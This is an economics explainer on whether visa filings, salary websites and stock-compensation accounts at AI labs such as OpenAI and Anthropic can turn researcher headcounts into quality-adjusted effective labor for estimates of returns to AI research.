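# Pay Data as a Measure of AI Researcher Quality and Effective Research Labor

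## What would it mean to adjust a count of AI researchers for quality?

Effective labor measures work in units of equal productivity, so a person who contributes twice as much as a colleague counts as two people. Economists have long estimated it from wages, on the reasoning that employers pay more for people who produce more. The same reasoning could apply to AI labs, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that develop the most capable AI systems. Some information about what these companies pay their researchers is public, in visa filings, salary websites, company accounts and news reports of recruitment packages. It is unclear whether these figures can improve on a plain count of staff, and the answer matters for estimates of how fast AI is likely to advance.

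The count enters those estimates through a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. In the model, the pace of technological progress depends on research effort and on the technology's current level, since each advance may make the next one harder to find. The return to research is the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Under steady growth, it equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort, so an error in measuring the growth of effort makes the estimated return wrong too.

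Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies this ratio to the possibility that AI could accelerate its own development with no growth in human staff or computing power. One of the two conditions for that is a return above one on research into the efficiency with which AI systems turn computing power into work. Tadepalli uses growth in lab staff as the measure of growth in research effort and sets it at 0.86 log points a year, or about a 2.4-fold increase annually. Efficiency grew by an estimated 0.92 log points a year, so the return is 1.07. If the average employee had also become 7 percent more productive each year, which a headcount would not show, the return would fall just below one.

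### What headcount leaves out

The most visible omission from a staff count is people's roles. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how readily computing power can replace researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek. They measured labor using staff counts from PitchBook, a database of private companies, which do not separate research and engineering staff from operations and product staff. They point out that this is not a problem if the ratio of the two groups stays constant. They also list "homogeneous, non-quality differentiated labor" among their simplifying assumptions.

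A constant ratio of researchers to total headcount looks doubtful for recent years. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) found that research made up 12 percent of open roles at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI in March 2026. Over the previous year, the share of sales and related roles rose from 17 to 31 percent at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 percent at OpenAI. Open roles are an imperfect measure of staffing, since a single listing may lead to ten hires or none. Whitfill and Wu's data end in 2024, before this shift, but extending their series with total headcount would count many salespeople as research input.

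Staff counts are also hard to compare between labs. Epoch AI, a research organization that publishes counts for the main AI companies, looks for full-time permanent employees and leaves out workers such as part-time contractors who produce training data. Its figure for Google covers the company's main AI division, whose support staff may work elsewhere in the company, while its figure for OpenAI covers everyone. Labs also differ in what they outsource, so two companies with the same number of employees may be buying quite different amounts of labor.

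Even in an accurate count of researchers, someone who works 60 hours a week would count the same as a colleague who works 35, and a new graduate the same as someone who has trained large models for a decade. Two people with identical careers would also count the same, even if one were a much better scientist. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) therefore ask the labs in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* to publish staff numbers by seniority and type of work, so that economists could treat researchers and engineers as separate inputs.

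These differences affect estimates of growth only when the mix of staff changes. If the share of a lab's staff who do research stays at a third, and their average quality stays the same, then headcount and effective labor grow at the same rate. A company that more than doubles its staff every year is unlikely to keep both constant. It is less clear whether average quality would rise or fall, since rapid hiring can dilute a strong founding team or bring in experience that the team lacked.

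### Why wages can serve as weights

To turn a headcount into effective labor, choose a reference worker, perhaps an ordinary engineer at the lab, and set that person's productivity at one. Everyone else gets a number relative to the reference worker, and effective labor is the sum:

effective labor = q₁ + q₂ + … + q_N

Here q₁ is the first person's productivity divided by the reference worker's, and so on for all N people. If a team has eight reference workers, one person who is half as productive and one who is three times as productive, its adjusted count is 8 + 0.5 + 3 = 11.5 units. The difficulty in practice is that nobody can observe the q's.

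Wages offer a way around this through marginal product, the extra output an employer gains by adding one more worker while other inputs stay fixed. Suppose one researcher adds $2 million a year to the value of what a lab produces, another adds $1 million, and both earn $800,000. A rival lab would profit by offering the first researcher more, and a third lab would then profit by outbidding the rival. This bidding pushes pay up toward what each person adds, but no higher, because employers are reluctant to pay more than that. In a competitive market, then, pay equals marginal product, and the ratio of two people's pay equals the ratio of their productivities.

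Pay only has to be proportional to marginal product, not equal to it, for the weights to work. Griliches (1970), in *Notes on the Role of Education in Production Functions and Growth Accounting*, expects rational employers to arrange their workforce so that marginal products are "roughly proportional to their relative wages". If every researcher received 60 percent of what they added, the ratios would be the same as if they received all of it. When pay is proportional, effective labor equals the pay-weighted headcount, which is each person's pay divided by the reference worker's pay, summed over everyone. The weights are wrong when some people receive a larger fraction of their marginal product than others, or when pay differs by more than ability does. Epoch AI suggests the latter when it argues that even a researcher twice as good as the median could earn far more than the median.

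Tadepalli has a different objection, which applies to any single sum of efficiency units, however accurate the weights. If research labor is one total, then some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. This is a good objection to large swaps. A marginal product is what one more person adds to the existing team, so pay ratios are informative about modest changes to that team, but they don't justify replacing its best member with many students.

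### Two established methods

The older method works with growth rates. Jorgenson and Griliches (1967), in *The Explanation of Productivity Change*, were trying to account for economic growth that economists could not trace to more capital or more hours of work. Their approach divides workers into groups and adds up the growth of each group's hours, with the group's share of total pay as its weight:

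growth in labor input = Σ (group's share of total pay × growth in group's hours)

Griliches later illustrated the principle with a small example. An economy has 10 unskilled workers who earn 1 each and 10 skilled workers who earn 2 each. The number of skilled workers then rises to 20. Headcount rises by 50 percent, from 20 to 30. Labor input, weighted by the original wages, rises by 67 percent, from 30 to 50. The quality of the average worker has therefore risen by about 11 percent (1.67 / 1.5 ≈ 1.11).

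The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) makes this adjustment in its productivity figures and calls it labor composition. In the version it described in 2016, BLS sorts workers from a household survey into cells by age, education and gender. It uses each cell's total hours and median hourly wage to calculate the cell's share of all wages in two consecutive years, then averages the two shares to get a weight. It multiplies each cell's growth in hours by its weight, adds up the results, and subtracts the growth in total hours to get the change in composition.

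Changes in who was working accounted for a third of the growth in labor input in US private business from 1987 to 2014. Hours grew by 0.8 percent a year and labor composition by 0.4 percent. Composition tends to improve faster in recessions, because younger and less educated workers usually lose their jobs first. A hiring boom at an AI lab could have the opposite effect if the new hires have less experience than the existing staff.

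BLS notes that if every group's hours grow at the same rate, differences in wages and wage growth have no effect on the growth of labor input. A pay rise at AI labs therefore cannot move the index by itself. It can only change the weights, which affect the index only when some groups' hours grow faster than others'.

Griliches acknowledged that such indexes were "not much more than accounting conventions" until someone tested them. To test them, he proposed estimating a production function with the number of workers and the quality index as separate inputs. If the index is right, a 1 percent rise in quality should raise output about as much as a 1 percent rise in the number of workers. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, so this test would have little statistical power on AI labs for now.

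The second method, used by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimates the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the typical wage of a highly educated worker. At a wage of $200,000, a budget of $1 billion counts as 5,000 effective researchers. The method needs no data on individuals, because a scientist who earns $2 million adds ten times the typical wage to spending and so counts as ten researchers. Using measures of this kind, they found that maintaining the regular doubling of computer chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

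Spending at an AI lab is harder to convert into research effort because so much of it goes to computing power. Cunningham and colleagues express growth in research effort as growth in total research spending minus growth in the prices of what it buys. They observe that no existing price index fits, since computing gets cheaper quickly while wages do not. They show that the same quantity can be calculated by weighting each input's growth by its share of spending and adding the results. This is the Jorgenson and Griliches formula with computing power as one more group. The formula can accommodate such different inputs, as BLS uses cost shares to combine inputs with units as different as hours of work and tons of coal. But it still needs a growth rate for human labor, and the measure researchers have for that is a headcount.

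### A lab of 100 people

Suppose a lab employs 90 people who earn $0.5 million a year each and 10 who earn $5 million each. The payroll is $45 million plus $50 million, or $95 million. If each of the 90 counts as one unit, the 100 people count as 190 pay-weighted units. Dividing the payroll by a typical wage of $0.5 million, following Bloom and colleagues, also gives 190.

Suppose a rival now tries to poach the top ten, and the lab doubles their pay to keep them. The payroll rises to $145 million and the pay-weighted headcount to 290. Measured research labor grows by 53 percent, though the same people are doing the same work. If the top ten are twice as productive as the rest, effective labor is 90 plus 20, or 110, both before and after the raise.

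The lab could also have reached 290 by hiring ten more top researchers at $5 million each, or by replacing its top ten with people twice as good, at twice the pay. The table compares the three cases, again assuming that the original top ten are twice as productive as the other 90.

| Event | Headcount | Pay-weighted headcount | Jorgenson–Griliches index (start = 100) | Effective labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
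| Starting point | 100 | 190 | 100 | 110 |
| Top ten's pay doubles | 100 | 290 | 100 | 110 |
| Ten more join at $5 million each | 110 | 290 | 152 | 130 |
| Ten people twice as good replace the top ten, at twice the pay | 100 | 290 | 100 | 130 |

The first event is a change in price, and the other two are changes in the labor itself. A payroll total alone doesn't show which kind of change occurred. The Jorgenson–Griliches index handles the pay rise correctly because nobody's hours have changed. For the same reason, it misses the improvement when the lab replaces researchers with better ones, since the top group has ten people before and after. Finer groups would help, but only if someone outside the lab could define them.

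The hiring case shows a separate error, which arises even though pay rates do not change. Effective labor grows by 18 percent, from 110 to 130, while the index grows by 52 percent. The top ten earned ten times as much as their colleagues from the start but were only twice as productive, so the index gives each new hire at that level too much weight. Holding pay at its first-year rates, as Griliches does in the example of skilled and unskilled workers, would bring the 290 units after the pay rise back to 190, but reducing 190 to 110 would also require evidence from outside the payroll about what the top ten contribute.

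## What do visa filings and salary websites record about pay at AI labs?

Outsiders can't see an AI lab's payroll, so a pay-weighted count must start from figures that labs or their staff make public. The most detailed come from US visa filings. Before a company can sponsor someone for an H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers, it must file a labor condition application (LCA) with the Department of Labor, stating the wage it offers. The Department publishes data from these forms every quarter, and several websites make the data searchable. Employers can face penalties for false statements on the form, so these figures are more trustworthy than anonymous reports of pay.

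### One filing, field by field

The table shows an application that OpenAI filed in June 2025. It comes from *Member of Technical Staff (Research & AI Systems Engineer) at OpenAI OpCo*, a page on H1B Salary Data, a website that republishes the government's data.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Employer | OpenAI OpCo, LLC |
| Job title | Member of Technical Staff (Research & AI Systems Engineer) |
| Occupation code | 15-1221, Computer and Information Research Scientists |
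| Wage offered | $400,000 to $600,000 |
| Prevailing wage | $179,837 (Level II) |
| Place | San Francisco, full time |
| Date filed | June 24, 2025 |
| Employment dates | July 15, 2025 to July 14, 2028 |
| Status | Certified |

OpenAI writes the job title itself and chooses the closest occupation code from a standard government list. This code covers computer science researchers of every kind, so someone who trains large language models gets the same code as someone who studies databases.

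The wage offered is base salary, meaning fixed cash pay without bonuses or stock. This filing gives a range of $400,000 to $600,000. Websites reduce such ranges to a single number in different ways. H1B Salary Data lists the bottom of the range, $400,000. MyVisaJobs, a similar site, uses the midpoint in its averages, which would be $500,000, or 25 percent higher.

The prevailing wage is a legal minimum. The government calculates it from a survey of local pay for the occupation and sets four levels based on the experience and responsibility the job requires. Level II is currently the 34th percentile of local pay, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *EPI comment on DOL proposed rule to update the prevailing wage methodology*. The bottom of OpenAI's range is 2.2 times this minimum, so the minimum probably didn't affect the offer. The level is also a poor guide to seniority at an AI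 lab, since a Level II job here pays at least $400,000.

New visas under the annual H-1B limit normally start on October 1, so a July start, three weeks after the filing, suggests that the person already had an H-1B and was extending it or moving from another employer.

"Certified" means only that the Department of Labor accepted the form. From October 2025 to June 2026 it processed 437,496 applications and denied 2,557, or 0.6 percent, according to its *LCA Selected Statistics FY2026 Q3*. The employer must then petition the immigration service for the visa. The service may refuse the petition, and the candidate may take another job. An LCA is evidence of what a lab was prepared to pay, but it doesn't show that the lab hired anyone.

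### Pay and people outside the filings

Stock is the largest omission from visa filings. *Here's How Much Money OpenAI Employees Make* (Shibu, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI employees receive an average of $1.5 million a year in stock awards, almost five times the median base salary in the company's 2025 filings. Suppose one researcher has a base salary of $300,000 and $500,000 a year in stock, while another has $400,000 and $5 million. The second earns 1.3 times as much as the first in base salary but 6.8 times as much in total compensation (base salary plus bonuses, stock and benefits). Weights based on LCA salaries would be close to equal for these two researchers, even though the lab values them very differently.

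The filings do not cover US citizens or permanent residents. They also omit holders of the O-1, a visa for people with extraordinary ability, because it requires no LCA. Some of the most accomplished foreign researchers qualify for an O-1, so the filings probably underrepresent top researchers even among foreign staff.

The law gives some reason to expect that the visa holders who do appear earn the same as their colleagues, though this is not certain. An employer must pay them the prevailing wage or the "actual wage" it pays similar staff in the same job, whichever is higher. If labs comply, an LCA for a research engineer is evidence of the base salaries of research engineers who are citizens.

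The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for higher minimum wages for visa workers, doubts that employers comply. It argues that visa holders have little bargaining power because those who lose their job must find another within 60 days or leave the country. It cites an estimate by the economist George Borjas that 9.4 percent of visa holders left their employer in fiscal year 2024, less than half the rate for comparable US workers. The concern is reasonable for the program as a whole but weaker for AI labs, which pay far above the minimum and compete for one another's staff. Also, if all visa holders were underpaid by the same percentage, their relative weights would not change.

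### Filings, positions and people

One person can account for several filings. An LCA lasts at most three years, so an extension requires a new one, as does a move to another employer. According to MyVisaJobs, a change of work location within the same company can also require a new form. The site estimates that the Department typically certifies more than three requests for every H-1B visa issued.

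One filing can also cover many people. The applications the Department processed between October 2025 and June 2026 were for 844,209 positions, an average of 1.9 per application. Some of those positions may never have been filled.

OpenAI's recent filings show how much this can distort a count. The immigration company Ellis counts positions instead of filings, and the locations in its *OpenAI OpCo, LLC H1B Salaries* (2026) sum to 1,806 positions. Ellis puts OpenAI's total staff at 2,700 and Shibu puts it at 4,000, so between 45 and 67 percent of the company would have needed a new visa filing within a year, which is hard to believe. A group of 30 positions in "San Franciso", all with a salary of exactly $250,000, is a clue to what happened. These are almost certainly a single application for 30 workers, with one spelling mistake.

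Applications like this also affect the pay figures. In 2025, nine OpenAI filings for AI systems engineers had an average salary of about $342,000. In Ellis's 2026 data, 187 positions with that title have a median salary of $252,500. The 2026 figure is about a quarter lower probably because OpenAI began filing applications for many workers at once, with a low starting salary that covers all of them, rather than because pay fell.

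The Department of Labor's own files allow a better count. Employers must divide the positions on each form into new jobs, extensions, transfers from other employers and several kinds of amendment, and the files keep these categories. An analyst can select a lab by its legal name, count each case number once, and separate new jobs from extensions. The Department warns that employers supply the data and that typing errors remain. It also leaves out the description of job duties, which would be the best evidence of whether a person does research, because the text is too long for a spreadsheet.

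Website totals can differ from official ones. MyVisaJobs lists 550,701 certified applications for fiscal year 2026. The Department of Labor had certified 409,668 by the end of June, and a final quarter as large as the previous year's would bring its total to about 520,000. The website's figure is closer to the Department's full-year total for 2025, which was 561,505 according to *LCA Selected Statistics FY2025 Q4*. The site may label its years differently, and the Department's total also includes two smaller visa programs.

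*H-1B Wage Analytics*, a personal project that uses the Department of Labor's files, has 120,532 records for October to December 2025. The Department's *LCA Selected Statistics FY2026 Q1* reports 83,116 applications processed in that quarter. The project matches records by case number and worksite, so an application that lists several worksites probably appears several times. The project also discards salaries above five times the prevailing wage as implausible. For the OpenAI job in the table, that would remove any salary above about $900,000. No filing in the OpenAI data is that high, but the rule, which is meant to catch typing errors, could remove the best-paid researchers from future data.

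"2026" can mean the calendar year or the government's fiscal year, which begins in October. The latest government files cover decisions from October 1, 2025 to June 30, 2026, according to *OFLC Releases Public Disclosure Data and Selected Program Statistics for Q3*, a notice from the immigration lawyers' association AILA. H1B Salary Data lists one OpenAI job in Mooresville, North Carolina, with a salary of $230,400 in 2025, and Ellis lists one in the same town with the same salary in 2026. These are probably the same filing from late 2025, which falls in calendar year 2025 and fiscal year 2026. The two samples therefore overlap, and changes between them do not measure a full year's growth in pay.

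### Base salaries at three labs

The table compares OpenAI with Thinking Machines Lab, a startup founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati. OpenAI's 2025 figures come from H1B Salary Data's *OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, and the startup's figures come from Ellis' *Thinking Machines Lab Inc. H1B Salaries* (2026).

| Lab and year | Source | Sample | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
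| OpenAI, 2025 | H1B Salary Data | 155 filings | $150,000 | $310,000 | $685,000 |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Ellis | 1,806 positions | $124,800 | $285,000 | $685,000 |
| Thinking Machines Lab, 2026 | Ellis | 41 positions | $96,678 | $194,834 | $550,000 |

Half of OpenAI's 2025 filings listed pay between $245,000 and $370,000. Shibu, citing a Business Insider analysis, reports a slightly higher count of filings for that year, over 160. The two counts are close, which makes it seem even more likely that the jump to 1,806 reflects a change in what is being counted.

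The figures for Thinking Machines Lab call for more caution. Its median salary of $194,834 is 4 percent above the average prevailing wage in its filings, $186,906. The median would be about this close if the company entered the prevailing wage, the legal minimum, as the bottom of its salary range. Salaries for the four positions with more specific titles, including a co-founder, range from $300,000 to $550,000 and probably better indicate what the company pays experienced staff.

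Anthropic's figures come from the fewest filings. *What top US tech firms pay their employees* (Nguyen, 2025) reports base salaries of up to $690,000 for Anthropic's research engineers, compared with up to $530,000 for technical staff at OpenAI. But *OpenAI and Nvidia CEOs didn’t flinch at Trump’s $100,000 H-1B visa fee* (Munis, 2026) reports only about 10 certified applications from Anthropic in the first quarter of 2025, and nearly 60 a year later. A maximum from so few filings may describe one or two jobs. By the end of 2025, OpenAI's highest figure had reached $685,000, narrowing the apparent gap between the two labs from $160,000 to $5,000.

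OpenAI's sample is large enough to compare roles. These are some of the titles in Ellis's 2026 data:

| OpenAI job title | Positions | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff, hardware engineering | 22 | $250,000 | $380,000 | $555,000 |
| Technical staff, research and AI systems | 75 | $245,000 | $370,000 | $530,000 |
| Technical staff, research scientist | 188 | $178,006 | $360,000 | $685,000 |
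| Technical staff, research engineer | 84 | $210,000 | $335,000 | $530,000 |
| Technical staff, no specialty given | 174 | $200,000 | $310,000 | $650,000 |
| Technical staff, software engineer | 411 | $170,000 | $255,000 | $490,000 |
| Finance staff | 42 | $170,000 | $250,000 | $380,000 |
| Go-to-market staff | 143 | $170,000 | $250,000 | $350,000 |

The median research scientist earns 41 percent more than the median software engineer. This is some support for using pay as a weight, because one would expect this gap if research skill were scarcer and more valuable to the lab. Other rows fit less well. Hardware engineers have a higher median than research scientists, and finance staff earn almost as much as software engineers. These salaries may accurately reflect what each person is worth to OpenAI, which also needs to design chips and satisfy investors, but they don't measure how much each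 person adds to research.

Many AI labs also give most of their researchers and engineers the same title, "Member of Technical Staff", whatever their seniority. At OpenAI, 174 positions have this title with no specialty, and their salaries range from $200,000 to $650,000. At Thinking Machines Lab, 37 of the 41 positions have it, and their pay varies nearly sixfold. An outsider can't tell whether the lowest and highest figures belong to a junior engineer and a senior scientist, or to two scientists of different ability.

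### New visa rules change the sample

In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, which applied mainly to people recruited from abroad. Renewals and people already in the country on student visas were exempt, according to Reuters' *Trump extends push for US$100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (2026). The fee therefore made it much more expensive to hire a new PhD from Oxford, but not one from Stanford.

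Total applications fell by 23.1 percent in the last three months of 2025 compared with a year earlier. Applications from the leading AI startups rose. Munis found that OpenAI's certified applications more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, while Google, Microsoft and Amazon had steep declines. For a lab that spends billions on computing power, $100,000 is a small addition to the cost of a researcher. OpenAI's applications include promotions and transfers between employers, so the increase doesn't mean that its hiring tripled.

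The fall was largest among companies that supply outsourced IT workers. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee For Another Year* (2026) cites a 92 percent drop in visa registrations by large firms of this kind. Because these firms tend to pay less than AI labs, fewer registrations from them would raise the average H-1B salary even if nobody got a raise. A study that compared lab salaries with that average would then wrongly suggest that AI researchers had become less exceptional.

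On June 8, 2026, a federal judge in Boston struck down the $100,000 H-1B fee as a tax that Congress had not authorized. According to the University of Michigan International Center's *$100,000 H-1B Fee Invalidated* (2026), the fee was back in force by June 12 while an appeals court considered the government's request to suspend the ruling. The court refused that request on July 24 (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). The government's appeal continued, and the National Law Review lists two other cases, including one in Washington, D.C., where a judge had upheld the fee in December 2025. Trump extended the order imposing the fee for another year in September 2026, although the government still could not collect the money.

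A replacement fee could affect AI labs more. In August 2026 the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposed charging $103,265 for every petition that counts toward the annual limit. The new fee would apply to most graduates of US universities who are getting their first H-1B, the group the earlier fee exempted.

The government has also changed how it allocates visas. It used to draw registrations at random when demand exceeded the limit. Since the draw for fiscal year 2027, held in early 2026, it enters a registration with a Level IV wage four times and one with a Level I wage once. The salary determines the wage level, regardless of the job's requirements. The $400,000 offer in the OpenAI filing would almost certainly qualify as Level IV, even though the filing describes a Level II job. The Economic Policy Institute reports that 82 percent of the registrations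 selected in that draw had wages at or above the 34th percentile for their occupation and area. Employers usually file an LCA after the draw, so most workers who aren't selected never appear in the data, and the new rule makes more of those workers low-paid.

*H-1B Wage Analytics* reports signs that employers are already raising salaries to improve their chances. It finds that median pay for Level IV jobs is about $15,000 higher in the season for new visas than at other times. But its filings predate the first weighted draw, and it identifies the season by a rule of thumb. The difference could easily come from different employers filing at different times of year.

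A proposed rule may also raise the legal minimum by moving the four prevailing wage levels from the 17th, 34th, 50th and 67th percentiles to the 34th, 52nd, 70th and 88th. Hindustan Times' *H-1B, green card applicants may face potential wage hikes as rule advances* (2026) reports that the rule had reached final federal review by November. Offers as high as the one in the OpenAI filing would probably not change. If Thinking Machines Lab does enter the minimum as its lowest salary, the lowest salaries in its filings would rise sharply even if its actual pay stayed the same.

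An analyst can avoid some of these problems by using only extensions and transfers between employers, which don't normally go through the draw and mostly weren't subject to the fee. The sample would be smaller and would exclude new arrivals, but changes in pay would be less likely to come from changes in visa policy. The higher minimum would still affect pay in this sample.

### Pay reported by employees and recruiters

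Levels.fyi, a website popular with software engineers, collects pay information that LCAs leave out. Contributors enter their employer, job title, level, location, experience, base salary, bonus and stock. Some provide an offer letter or tax form as proof, but the site doesn't require one. It covers citizens as well as visa holders, and it shows companies' job levels side by side so users can compare, for example, a senior engineer at Google with one at Meta.

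This matching works best at large companies with well-known job ladders. It is harder at a lab where most technical staff share a title, because contributors may not know their level or may guess it from their experience. Two people listed at the same level could then have quite different jobs.

The usual way to annualize a stock grant is to divide its value by the number of years it takes to earn, so a grant of $2 million over four years becomes $500,000 a year. The result depends on the share price the contributor used, which matters a great deal at private companies whose value is changing quickly. If two employees received identical grants two years ago, and one enters the original value while the other enters the current value, the site would show different pay for each.

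Glassdoor asks current and former staff for their pay and displays an estimated range for each job title. It combines bonuses, stock and other extras into "additional pay". It can confirm that a contributor has a working email address, but this is not evidence that the salary is correct. Its broad titles and estimated ranges make it less useful than Levels.fyi for a company where most of the pay is stock.

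Neither website draws a random sample. People may be more likely to contribute when they are looking for a new job or are proud of an offer, and those with unusual packages may hold back for fear that colleagues will recognize them. Small samples are especially likely to miss the highest earners. Suppose 1 percent of a lab's staff earn more than $10 million a year, and 30 employees chosen at random report their pay. The chance that none of the 30 earns that much is 74 percent (0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74), and it is higher if highly paid people are less willing to report.

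The nearest equivalent for China is BOSS Zhipin, a recruitment app where employers advertise jobs with a monthly salary range. Many listings also include the number of monthly payments in a year, which can exceed 12 because of bonuses. A job at 60,000 to 90,000 yuan a month with 14 payments would pay 840,000 to 1.26 million yuan a year. The advertised ranges come before any negotiation, usually omit stock, and don't show who accepted the job. They are still useful for labs such as DeepSeek, whose staff in China don't appear in US visa filings. But comparing an advertised range in Hangzhou with a certified wage in San Francisco would be misleading without a common definition of pay.

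### What the sources can measure together

Readers can check visa filings and salary websites against each other. If contributors to Levels.fyi report base salaries for OpenAI research engineers close to the $335,000 median in the filings, their reports about stock are more credible. If the two differ widely, the cause may be a different mix of seniority, or the low starting salaries listed on applications that each cover many workers. Agreement on base pay would rule out some careless or invented entries, but it would not prove that the stock figures are right.

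The filings alone are enough to set rough weights for broad roles. If the median OpenAI software engineer, at $255,000, is the reference worker, the 347 positions with "research" in the title count as about 485 units, or 1.4 each. The average base salary across all 1,806 positions is $296,803, so the pay-weighted headcount is about 2,100, only 16 percent more than the plain count.

Weights this close to one have little effect on estimates of growth. If researchers count as 1.4 and everyone else as 1, raising the research share of staff from 20 to 40 percent increases average quality by about 7 percent. An annual improvement of that size would bring Tadepalli's estimated return to research below one, but a lab would have to double its research share in a single year to achieve it.

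The ambiguity of job titles is just as large. Positions with "research" in the title make up 19 percent of OpenAI's filings. Including AI systems engineers and technical staff with no specialty raises the share to 39 percent. An analyst who changed which titles count as research from one year to the next could produce the whole 7 percent with no change in staff.

Pay data could change the estimates most by showing differences between individuals, but these sources contain the least information about those differences. OpenAI's highest base salary, $685,000, is 2.7 times that of the median software engineer. Nguyen reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, claimed Meta had offered members of his team signing bonuses of $100 million. Someone who accepted such an offer could appear in a visa filing with the same base salary as a colleague who received no such bonus.

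## How should stock and options be valued when they make up most of the pay?

Visa filings leave out stock, the largest part of pay at an AI lab, and company accounts don't give a single figure for it. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19, 2026, and journalists have drawn two very different figures from its prospectus, the document that describes a company to new investors. Staff cost Anthropic about $1.3 million per employee per year, while the stock awards outstanding at the listing were worth about $44 million per employee, 34 times as much. Both figures are calculated correctly, but the second mostly reflects the rise in Anthropic's share price, so it is a poor measure of researcher quality.

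### Options, RSUs and profit units

A stock option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the exercise price. US tax rules push companies to set the exercise price no lower than the share's value on the day of the grant, so an option pays only if the share price rises. Someone with an exercise price of $3 gains $80 per share if the share price reaches $83 and nothing if it falls to $2.

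A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a company's promise to deliver a share once conditions such as length of service or a public listing are met. The holder pays nothing for the share, so an RSU keeps some value even when the share price falls. Startups often give options in their early years and switch to RSUs later, when a high exercise price would make options risky for new hires.

For years, OpenAI gave its staff a third kind of award, profit participation units. These were claims on the company's future profits instead of shares in its ownership, because a nonprofit controlled OpenAI and limited what investors could earn. Like options, such units normally pay only for growth in the company's value after the grant, but they have no exercise price. OpenAI had no profits to distribute, so staff mostly made money by selling their units to investors in sales the company arranged. OpenAI moved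 to ordinary stock when it restructured in October 2025.

These awards usually vest, meaning the employee earns them gradually, often over four years. Someone who leaves after two of the four years keeps half the award and forfeits the rest.

### Four values for one award

Grant-date fair value is the accounting value of an award on the day the company grants it. For RSUs, it is the number of units times the value of a share. An option is never worth more than the share it covers, and companies estimate its value with a pricing model that uses the exercise price, the share price, how much the share price tends to move, and how long the holder is likely to wait before exercising.

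At a private company, an outside appraiser usually estimates the share's value. Investors in startups mostly buy preferred stock, which entitles them to get their money back before other shareholders if the company is sold for a low price. Employees get common stock, which lacks this protection and is hard to sell, so the appraiser values it at a discount. If investors have just paid $40 a share and the appraiser values common stock at $30, a grant of 10,000 RSUs costs $300,000 in the accounts, while a recruiter may describe it to the candidate as $400,000. The discount tends to shrink as a listing approaches, so two identical offers made a year apart can have different accounting values even if investors would pay the same price.

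The second value is the expense the company books in a given period. Accountants spread the grant-date fair value over the years in which the employee earns the award, so a $4 million grant earned over four years normally adds $1 million to each year's costs. Later changes in the share price do not normally alter the expense.

RSUs that depend on a listing are an exception. Under US accounting rules, a company books their cost only once the listing is probable, and in practice accountants don't treat a listing as probable until it happens. A researcher can work for three years toward $3 million of RSUs while the company records no cost for them. When the company lists, it books at once the full cost for the work already done, still at the grant-date value.

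A third value comes from employee share sales, in which a private company lets investors buy stock from its staff. Real buyers paid this price, which is an advantage over an appraisal. But companies usually limit who may sell and how much, so multiplying an employee's whole holding by the sale price overstates the cash they could raise.

The fourth is the value at or after a public listing, when anyone can look up the price but employees may still have to wait to sell. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026) reports that Anthropic staff other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their stock on the first day and another 35 percent after the company's 2026 earnings. Someone with $44 million in freely tradable stock could have sold $4.4 million of it on the first day.

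How stock is valued matters even at companies that have been public for decades. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year*, reports that Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was paid $10.9 million. Under a second measure that US regulators require, which includes changes in the value of unvested stock, his pay was $213.9 million.

### What Anthropic's staff cost in one quarter

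Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on its staff in the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) puts this at $106,920 per employee per month, or $1.28 million a year. The total covers wages, bonuses, benefits, payroll taxes and stock, according to *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of Business Insider's reporting.

Stock made up $1.07 billion of the $1.7 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026). On an annual basis, that is about $810,000 per employee, and everything else comes to $475,000. Bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes probably explain some of the difference between that $475,000 and the $297,000 average base salary in OpenAI's visa filings.

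These averages are based on Anthropic's headcount of 5,300 on September 30, the last day of the quarter. The headcount had grown fivefold since the end of 2024. If growth was steady, it averaged about 4,700 during the quarter, and the annual cost per employee was $1.4 million. The figures also cover all employees, including many salespeople.

A larger problem is that the expense leaves out some of the stock. At the end of September, Anthropic had $32.3 billion of RSU costs that it had not yet booked, 30 times the stock expense for the quarter. Some of this is for work that staff have yet to do, but some is probably for work already done, on RSUs that depended on the listing. *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) reports that RSUs granted to two of the founders in 2026 would start to pay out only once the company was public. Other employees may well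 have had similar terms.

Suppose the $32.3 billion covers four years of work. That is $8.1 billion a year, or about $1.5 million per employee. If the third-quarter expense included none of the RSUs, adding this amount would bring the full annual cost of an employee to about $2.8 million, more than twice the reported figure. If the third-quarter stock expense was entirely for RSUs, this amount would replace it and the total would be $2.0 million.

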